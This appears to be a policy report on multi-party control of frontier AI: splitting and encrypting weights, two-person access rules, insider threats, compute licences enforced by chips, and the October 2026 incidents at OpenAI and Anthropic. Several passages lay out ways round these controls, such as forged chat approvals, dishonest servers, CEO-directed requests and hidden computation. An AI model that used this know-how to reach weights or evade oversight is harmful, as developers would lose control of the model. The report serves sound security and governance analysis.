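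The security of a split model depends on how hard it is to replace the missing part. Martic and colleagues called this the model completion problem, and measured how much training it would take to restore the model's performance for someone who has the training data and some of the parameters. They tested image recognition models and agents that played video games, and found that completion was harder for the agents. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing parameters than on their number.

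Their networks were tiny by current standards, and missing parts may be easier to replace in language models. Researchers have removed several layers from such models and restored most of their performance with brief further training. A party with nine tenths of a model might therefore be close to having the full model's performance.

If a split model must still run when one holder is absent, each holder needs a larger share of it. For example, a company could let any two of three parties run a model by cutting it into three equal parts and giving each party a different two. Any pair would then have the whole model, but each party alone would hold two thirds of it.

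The intermediate numbers can also leak information. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) cites recent attacks that reconstructed users' inputs from the numbers passed between parts of a model, and others that recovered weights a scheme had tried to hide by shuffling. Splitting a model makes it harder to steal, but gives no guarantee comparable to that of Shamir's scheme. It also offers no protection if the chief executive controls both sets of servers.

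### Calculating with numbers nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation extends secret sharing from keys to whole calculations. For example, two parties could hold a weight of 7 as shares of 10 and 14, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by a known input of 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3, giving 13 and 8 modulo 17. These add up to 21, which is 7 × 3, or 4 modulo 17. Neither party has seen the weight. But if the input is also secret, the parties have to exchange messages for each multiplication, and the many steps in a language model other than addition and multiplication take several rounds of messages.

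Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. This avoids most of the messages between computers but takes far more computing. Combining it with a split key gives multi-party control, because a quorum must help decrypt each answer.

The multi-party result in the table is for a system called PUMA and comes from a review, *From Models to Services* (2026). The other results come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) and *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

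| Source | Method | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, in *From Models to Services* | Multi-party computation, three parties | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per generated token |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 21.6 seconds to read a 128-token prompt, on eight GPUs |
| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | Homomorphic encryption | GPT-2 small, about 0.1 billion parameters | 544 seconds per generated token |
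| Kanpak and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption with a split key | Only the last layer of a small model | 56 to 255 seconds per query, with help from a GPU |

At PUMA's speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. The much faster result from You and colleagues covers only reading the prompt, not writing an answer. Their system also protects users from the company by encrypting their text, but it leaves the weights readable. Multi-party control of a model needs to protect the weights from people inside the company.

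It would be unwise to rank these systems by speed. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems for private use of language models and similar networks, and found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible. The other pairs differed in what they hid, which parties had to be trusted, or which overheads were counted. The largest model in the 62 papers had 13 billion parameters, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. The audit projects that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours of computing per token, plus terabytes of communication to set up. It also cites an estimate that homomorphic encryption is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. At that rate, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take more than a day.

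Many of the systems also assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. That may be reasonable for two hospitals with a contract, but it is a poor assumption about someone trying to seize control of a powerful AI system. Protecting against parties who cheat takes considerably more computation and communication.

The design from Kanpak and colleagues comes closest to shared custody. Several organizations start with the same public model, and each trains a last layer on its own data. A server combines the encrypted layers without decrypting them. The organizations generate the encryption key jointly, so none ever has the whole key or the combined layer. A quorum of them must cooperate to release each answer. The combined layer classified 61% to 79% of test items correctly, compared with 20% to 48% for an organization working alone.

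The holders also cannot tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model, a weakness that matters for any quorum. A dishonest server could send them parts of the model to decrypt, and they would help steal it while believing they were answering a query. Kanpak and colleagues prove that the scheme therefore needs an honest server.

Training is another obstacle. Kanpak and colleagues considered training under encryption impractical even for their small models, so each organization trained without it. A company that trains a frontier model in the ordinary way has a readable copy before any of these methods can protect it.

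### Confidential computing as a compromise

Confidential computing is fast enough to use now, but it requires trust in hardware. A processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the computer's operating system and administrators cannot read. Through remote attestation, the processor can also produce a signed statement that identifies the program running inside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as assurance that a given output came from a given program and input.

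Key holders could use this to control a model in operation:

1. They inspect a program that runs the model and has no function for exporting the weights.
2. A quorum approves the program's digital fingerprint.
3. A server starts the program in a protected area and sends proof of the fingerprint to a key service.
4. The key service, which also runs in a protected area, releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches.

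The holders then approve each new version of the program instead of each use of the model, so a server can restart at night without their approval.

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) built a training system along these lines, described in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*. The owners of the data and of the model each encrypt their contributions and give their keys to a service, which releases them only to programs running the right code with the agreed settings. The system also isolates the training code so that it cannot send data elsewhere. This isolation added 3.6% to the time needed to train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The usual attestation mainly covers what is in memory at the start and can miss later changes, so Chen and colleagues had to extend it.

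How much slower a protected model runs depends on the chip. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that models with 3 and 4 billion parameters ran about 14 times slower inside Intel's protected environment than on an unprotected graphics chip. But an unprotected Intel-type processor was already 13 times slower, so the protection itself added only about 8%. Some graphics chips, starting with Nvidia's H100, now have their own protected mode, which should avoid most of the slowdown.

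Attestation confirms which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approved program has a hidden function for exporting weights, the key service will still release the key. The holders therefore need to understand the code or rely on someone independent who does. The chip's manufacturer is in effect another key holder, since anyone who could forge its signatures could make an unprotected machine look protected.

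Physical attacks on confidential computing have succeeded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge them but leave them outside the scope of their design, as is common when the main worry is a cloud provider's staff working remotely. That exclusion is harder to justify if the insider is the head of the company that owns the data center, because he can decide who gets near the machines. Placing the servers in a building that an outside key holder guards would reduce that risk, but it would give the outsider physical access instead.

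## Controlling access to model weights inside a company

A company can encrypt its stored weights, but it has to decrypt them to run or retrain a model, and some staff need access during that work. The usual safeguard is a two-person rule.

### How a request works

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a set of recommendations from July 2023, starts from the principle that nobody should have standing access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the version that the company built for its weights:

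1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, so a thief who has only her password cannot make a request.
2. She explains why she needs the weights.
3. A second person approves or refuses the request at the time she makes it.
4. If the second person approves, the system opens access for a limited period.
5. Access closes automatically when the period ends.

The time limit matters almost as much as the second person. Suppose 50 employees each need the weights for two hours a week. If they had standing access, their accounts could reach the weights for a combined 8,400 hours a week. With the time limit, the total is 100 hours, so a thief who took over one of the accounts at a random moment would have a 1 in 84 chance of finding access open. Otherwise, the thief would have to request access and give a colleague a convincing reason.

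The procedure also makes monitoring easier. If every legitimate session requires an approved request, a session without one is a clear sign of trouble. The approval should name the model, the machine and the operation, because permission to test a model on one server should not let anyone copy it to another.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a two-terabyte model with a trillion parameters in 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, giving security staff time to notice it. A limit like this slows a theft even if both the requester and the approver are dishonest, as long as they cannot change it. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not yet consider them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

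### Who can change the approval software

An engineer who can change the approval software could make it accept his own approval as the second one. The servers that answer customers also read the weights far more often than people do, and nobody approves each read, so anyone who can change the server software can reach the weights too.

The two-person rule therefore has to cover code. For the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team to look after the most sensitive parts. It also checks signatures when it builds and deploys the software, because otherwise an insider could get one version reviewed and install another.

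The people who run the login system need similar limits. An administrator who can create accounts could set one up for a fake colleague and use it to approve his own request, or reset a real colleague's security key and approve the request as that person. Two people should have to agree before anyone gains the power to approve access to weights.

To save time, Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. As an example, it mentions minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. This is a sensible way to save effort, but an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful line in a later "minor" update.

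In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. Some ways around the controls evidently still existed. This is normal for a new security system, but each exception may let someone reach the weights without a second person's approval.

### From a recommendation to a standard

In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It was already putting the rule in place itself. It compared the rule to the two keys of a bank vault and argued that even small AI companies could adopt it. It also suggested that governments could require such practices from their AI suppliers.

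In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was protecting its new model, Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights. These controls were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological or chemical ones. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had this ability and applied the standard as a precaution. The two-party system it described was narrower than the one it had recommended in 2023, because it covered access to weights and only some changes to code.

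The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic has dropped a stronger commitment, described by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

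### What other frameworks and laws require

Companies and regulators often use a 2024 scale from RAND, an American research institute, to describe weight security. Its third level, SL3, should stop organized criminals and many dishonest insiders. SL4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should withstand their highest-priority operations. The table compares Anthropic's standards with the 2025 frameworks of four other developers and with two sets of public rules.

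| Framework or law | Protection for weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard | Protection against most attackers, but not against state programs that target the company or insiders with access to weight systems |
| Anthropic, 2026 recommendations for the industry | Roughly SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Security controls before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development for a "Critical" one |
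| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities |
| Meta | Access for a core research team only if a model is high-risk, and for a few experts if the risk is critical |
| xAI | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing |
| EU code of practice | A security goal that covers insiders, with access only for the people and software that need it |
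| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders |

Most of these texts set a goal and let each company choose the method. That has some merit, because a fixed two-signature rule could go out of date. But a company could meet a general goal on paper while letting a few senior engineers each access the weights alone.

Leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models. A two-person rule can prevent tampering or theft before the release, but it can't protect the weights once they are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks, and none of the companies was Chinese.

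Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, and it was not clear who could veto a decision. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover risk management in general, not only weight security, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 changes.

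Stelling and colleagues also note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage companies from making precise promises. A regulator can check a rule like "two people must approve every access to weights", so writing it is much riskier for a company than writing "appropriate access controls".

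### Promises and audited practice

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and outsiders know much less about what companies do in practice. Anthropic reported that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improvement, and it holds several general security certifications. These are evidence that auditors have examined its security program, but outsiders cannot learn from a certificate how often employees refuse a colleague's request for weights.

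Under its current policy, Anthropic hires an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that describe its security measures. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. If the trustees asked, a reviewer could examine weight access in detail.

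A company could help outsiders judge its two-person rule, without revealing much to an attacker, by publishing how many access requests its staff made, what share their colleagues refused, and how many exceptions were in force. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of requests would suggest either that requesters are very careful or that approvers are not checking the requests.

### Which insiders the standard covers

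The ASL-3 standard covers threats from ordinary employees and corporate espionage teams, but not from "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access. Anthropic therefore did not commit to protecting against anyone who can use the two-party procedure, although the procedure is partly a check on these people and may well stop some of them.

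The definition also led to a public dispute about data centers. Anthropic's customers use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run on those companies' machines. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights, and that a competent team with physical access to the servers and control of the access logs could do it without much difficulty. The standard promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

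Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, who could include people at partner companies. He doubted that those companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such a theft. He later added that, as he understood it, data-center staff with physical access to the machines but no authorized access to weights were in scope, and that Anthropic was well protected against them.

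Habryka objected that almost nobody would understand "insider" to include another company's executives. He estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He mainly wanted the policy to be clear, and did not call Anthropic's choice reckless.

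The text of the standard gives some support to both sides. It defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which favors Habryka. But the footnote sorts insiders by their access to systems and does not mention who employs them, which favors Karnofsky. Anthropic could settle the matter by stating which staff at cloud providers the standard covers. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification.

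The dispute matters for multi-party authorization because requiring two approvals at Anthropic does not stop someone who can read a server's memory without using Anthropic's software. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval before they deploy a model. But it told Habryka that it could not discuss specific partnerships, so outsiders cannot verify whether those controls would stop a determined executive.

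### The cases of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden a recorder in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), he was not authorized to enter the room, but cameras showed him near it about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

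This is weak evidence that OpenAI's weight controls work, because nothing public suggests that he tried to get past them. Prosecutors describe an attempt to record conversations, which a two-person rule for weights does not protect. Recorded conversations can still help someone steal the weights later, for example by revealing where the company keeps its best model or which employees approve access to it.

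OpenAI gradually disabled an engineer's access while it investigated him, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Time-limited access could make this easier. A company can let a suspect's current permission run out and refuse his next request, which may alert him less than closing his account would. But the colleague who receives that request may not know about the investigation, so the system should send the suspect's requests to the security team without telling the suspect.

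The second case began when AI agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, ran the agents while taking part in a program that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. The agents entered through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said they did not reach weights, source code or customer conversations.

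The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all its testing. It added that the researchers had first spent several days failing to breach Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, 2026). Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report and thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

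The break-in to the sales and personnel software did not lead to the weights, but Cathedral says that it deliberately held back, and a real thief would have kept going. Internal messages could show him who approves requests and what a normal one looks like, and salary records could help him choose whom to bribe. A company should not accept approvals by chat message, since an intruder in the chat system could forge one. Requiring a physical key for each request, as Anthropic does, is safer, provided that the approver needs one too.

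Three months earlier, Anthropic had recommended central control of outside applications to guard against the theft of weights. It turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

### When the request comes from the top

The two-person rule is a much weaker check on the chief executive, who could tell an engineer to request the weights and the engineer's manager to approve. Both would use their own keys and enter a plausible reason, and the log would look normal.

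Anthropic addresses this problem in its recommendations for the industry, which say that once AI can automate AI research, companies should keep insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on using models. Anthropic is right to worry about insiders at every level, but it does not promise to follow the recommendation unless others do, and the recommendation applies only after a company concludes that its models have reached that threshold. An executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model might act before then.

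Anthropic's plan for that stage includes keeping complete logs of critical development work and having AI systems search them for suspicious behavior by people or other AI systems. This could catch a lot, but if the results go only to people who report to the chief executive, he can tell them to ignore a warning.

An outside approver would be a stronger check. Getting an outsider's approval every time an engineer debugs a server would be impractical, but approval could be required for a few actions, such as moving weights to a new location, running a top model outside the monitored systems without safeguards, and changing the approval software. The approval software has to reject these requests if they lack the outsider's signature, and the outsider needs a way to confirm that the company is really running that software.

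The cloud provider could fill this role, since it already controls the machines and the AI company's chief executive cannot dismiss the provider's staff. But Habryka worries that those same staff might steal the weights, and a provider may be a competitor or shareholder of the company it checks. It would be safer to let the provider block an export without letting it decrypt or copy the weights. Even then, it might approve whatever a large customer asked for.

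Alerts to the board are easier to introduce. The system could notify directors automatically when an executive requests weights, when someone grants an exception, or when the company removes an approver. Anthropic currently promises to tell its board promptly about confirmed reports of policy violations that pose a material safety risk. That sensibly spares directors false alarms, but it depends on people inside the company investigating honestly. An automatic alert would not need anyone's permission. The company should store a copy of each alert where its administrators cannot delete it.

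An alert is useful only if there is time to act on it. Directors who learned of an export after 27 minutes would be too late to stop it, but a two-day delay before any transfer to a new location would let them object. A legitimate export can usually wait that long.

Approvers also need protection when they refuse a request. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report violations of its policy, and a report about the officer responsible for the policy must be able to reach a board member. The company could let an employee who refuses a request from the chief executive use the same route. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal act, but an order to copy weights to a new data center may be legal.

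A refusal should also be final unless someone more independent reviews it. Suppose that 20 colleagues can approve a request, and that each would refuse an improper one nine times out of ten. If they judge independently and the requester can ask them all, there is an 88% chance that at least one will approve. The system should therefore send a refused request to the outside approver, along with the first colleague's reasons. For at least a year, the company should also need the board's consent to dismiss or reassign the colleague who refused.

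## Requiring several signatures before a training run

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's steps as voluntary, so Anthropic can presumably end the delay whenever it likes. Under multi-party control of compute, a company could not decide alone to start a large run, because several independent parties would first have to sign a permission for it.

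### Votes and vetoes over compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposed giving several parties votes or vetoes over the "start switch" for very large uses of compute. Manufacturers would modify AI chips to start a job only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The proposal targets compute because chips are physical, easy to count and made by very few companies, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm.

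Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think it may be justified only in extreme cases. The 19 co-authors also disagree about which of the paper's proposals, if any, would be desirable. Multi-party control could stop one reckless developer from imposing risks on everyone else, but it could also give enormous power to each party with a veto.

They cite permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. Someone who had the chips would still need the signatures to start a training run, just as someone who has a nuclear weapon still needs the code to use it.

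### What key holders would need to know

Key holders who know only the size of a run cannot judge it. Sastry and colleagues say that they must know its relevant features, without listing them. A useful request would probably state:

- the most operations (additions and multiplications) that the run may use, and on which chips
- the model it starts from, if any, and how many operations went into that model
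- digital fingerprints of the training code and data, so that nobody can swap them after approval
- the tests planned during training, and the results that would make the company stop
- who may use the finished model, and where the company will store its weights

Companies keep many of these details secret. A competitor who learned how much compute went into a model, for example, could work out the cost of matching it. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose carefully limiting what key holders see. They also recommend research on zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a company prove a claim about a run, such as its maximum size, without revealing anything else.

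Software cannot check every claim, so people must look for poisoned data or a weak test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Key holders could rely on such evaluators if the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

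### A request enforced by the data-center operator

Suppose that a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 rented chips. If each chip usefully performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run will take about 69 days. The request could go through these steps:

1. The company sends its application to the key holders.
2. They question the company and the evaluators. Those who approve sign the same document, each with a separate signature.
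3. The data-center operator checks that the signatures meet the quorum and opens the 50,000 chips to the project.
4. The operator counts the chip-hours, of which the run should need about 83 million.
5. The permission expires after 30 days. The company submits its test results, and the run continues only if a quorum renews the permission.
6. The operator closes access when the run reaches its limit.

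Much of this could start now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of controlling compute and rates access control by cloud providers as currently deployable. Providers already suspend accounts, and they record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing and other purposes. Classifiers have identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their training.

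The data center's operator is a weak enforcer because it earns money from the run. Sastry and colleagues would therefore have regulators decide who gets access and operators only enforce those decisions. This arrangement does not help when the developer owns the data center, because its chief executive can tell staff to start without the signatures. A developer that rents its chips could move to a country with looser rules or split the run among several operators.

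### The same request enforced by the chips

If the chips checked the signatures themselves, key holders would not have to trust the operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for this called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that can read all data going into or out of the AI chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

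The key holders in the example would now sign an operating licence, a time-limited permission that the chips need to do the work. It would name the run, its limit and an expiry date. Each guarantee processor would check the signatures against public keys installed at the factory, and let its chip start if enough signatures were valid.

The guarantee processors would also count operations. Whenever a chip passed on a partial result, its guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt for the operations that went into it, and the next processor would add its own. The total would include every operation since training began from random numbers, and the processors would block any step that took it over the limit. One unsolved problem is how to keep a developer from hiding extra computation in what it presents as training data.

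The licence has to expire because the chips' owner controls which messages reach them and could block an order to stop. The owner could not forge the renewal that the chips need to keep running.

Designers could choose how many governments must sign. If a licence needs signatures from all five members of a group, any one of them can stop a run. That may be acceptable for the largest runs, but if everyday work also needed such a licence, one government could shut down the whole industry. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. Those states could then disable someone's chips only if they all agreed.

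The worst arrangement would be for one government to issue all the licences for its territory. A head of state who wanted to seize power could then switch off the AI systems that his opponents used.

Someone could also sabotage the chips before they reached the data center. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors closely examine about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of examining at least one. With a single doctored device, the chance would be 0.1%. Breaking a limit on large training runs would take many doctored devices, but stealing a model's weights might take only one, so sampling protects the limit much better than it protects the weights.

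Rival states may not trust the same manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that a device containing both could lock down whenever their outputs differed. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

### Who can change the rules

Besides checking licences, flexHEG chips could enforce general rules, such as a ban on training above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. Anyone who could rewrite those rules alone would control every chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a basic arrangement in which major states or groups of states act as approvers:

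- Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
- Each version of the rules expires after a set time, for example three months.
- A majority of approvers can extend the current version if they cannot all agree on a new one.

Requiring unanimity keeps some states from writing rules that target another. But no new restriction can pass until the most risk-tolerant state accepts it, and a larger group is likely to include a more risk-tolerant state.

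Foreign approvers may not protect a country's own citizens very well, because two leaders, like two rival companies, could trade approvals.

The main alternative is a supermajority, possibly with more votes for some states than others. Suppose a change needs ten of 15 votes. A state would need six votes to block it, because if it had only five, the others would still have ten. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, here five, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would bring back their vetoes. A supermajority without such vetoes could restrain a state that was gaining too much power, but states might agree to it only if they did not know which of them it would restrain.

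The expiry date makes chip owners install new rules. Without it, a state could keep the old version on its chips after the others had accepted stricter limits. But if there were no way to extend the rules, every chip would lock when negotiations failed. An approver that had secretly defeated the controls on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips.

If a majority of approvers can extend the rules, no single approver can make demands by refusing. With only three approvers, however, two can still refuse together and make demands of the third. Letting any one approver extend the rules would prevent this, but a state could then agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and use them in a hidden data center. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but the state could claim to have lost the hidden chips in transit. Aarne and Petrie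 also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and cannot sign two conflicting versions.

Deadlock would be less harmful if chips always allowed a minimum of computation. Chips with expired rules could still work in small clusters with slow outside connections, or run models that the approvers had permanently cleared. Aarne and Petrie compare this minimum to a bill of rights, since later rules could not take it away. They expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

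They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only loosen. After a serious accident, for example, new chips might start with a ban on all large jobs, and approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Making updates optional would have much the same effect, because owners would install only versions that gave them more freedom. But approvers could then neither force owners to fix a security flaw nor tighten a limit that turned out to be too loose. That is a serious drawback for a limit on compute, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of operations.

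### Whether states would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement to limit AI development. If one defects, the other abandons the agreement too, and they race. The model has four quantities:

- The value of keeping the agreement is 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
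- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that defects first therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and the state wins it. Cooperation holds if the expected value of defecting is less than the value of keeping the agreement:

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

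Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the highest chance of winning at which cooperation still holds:

P(W|D) < 1 / [U(W) · (1 − P(doom))]

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. The threshold is then 1/1.35, or 0.74, so defecting is worthwhile for a state only if its chance of winning is above 74%. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% |
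|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

If P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), the threshold is above 100%, and defecting is never worthwhile. P(doom) must be above 33% for this to happen when U(W) is 1.5, and above 50% when U(W) is 2.

The value of winning, U(W), affects the result more than the risk of catastrophe does. With U(W) at 1.5, a state would need more than a 67% chance of winning to prefer racing, even if a race carried no risk of catastrophe. But 1.5 is a guess, and Aarne and Petrie write that U(W) would be from 2 to 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. With P(doom) at 10%, a state with an even chance of winning would prefer to race if U(W) exceeded about 2.2. A leader who expected to rule the winning state unopposed might also value victory more than its citizens would.

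Another important assumption is that losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74% to 61%.

The condition also assumes that each state trusts the other to cooperate. Suppose that whoever defects first has a 70% chance of winning, which is below the threshold. Defecting first is then worth 0.945, and defecting second is worth 0.405. A state that thought its rival had more than a 9% chance of defecting first would do better to defect now. Fast detection makes the agreement much less fragile. If it cut the first defector's chance of winning to 55%, defecting would make sense only if the state put the risk of betrayal above 66%.

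The leading state may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.08 in the main example, so its rival would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leading state. Without concessions, the leading state would join only if it thought P(doom) was above about 17%.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if states only verified that their rivals followed the rules than if the chips enforced them. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a flaw can unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked, which raises P(W|D). However, verification leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a breakdown could lead to a very fast and dangerous race.

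### How close the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated multi-party control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and reported that no prototype existed. Unanswered questions included how to manage the keys, who would choose the key holders, what would happen if one did not respond, and how much delay the signatures would add.

Nvidia's H100 chip already supports remote attestation. But when Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025, its protected mode did not cover jobs that ran on several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic.

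Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if the companies had started in April 2026, the chips would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, although manufacturers might be able to retrofit some features.

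Nobody appears to have published a prototype of multi-party approval for large training runs since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to verify a cluster's traffic when the two sides do not trust the same processor. The design uses existing components but is still conceptual, and it would check what a cluster had done, not require approval beforehand. *Agora* (2026) describes a gatekeeper that screens computers before they join a training run over the internet, but the gatekeeper is a single service. *WADJET* (2026) covers authorizing whole jobs on FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that companies do not normally use to train frontier models.

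### How a compute threshold misses its target

A rule that requires signatures must specify which training runs it covers, and the usual proposal is a threshold based on the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point.

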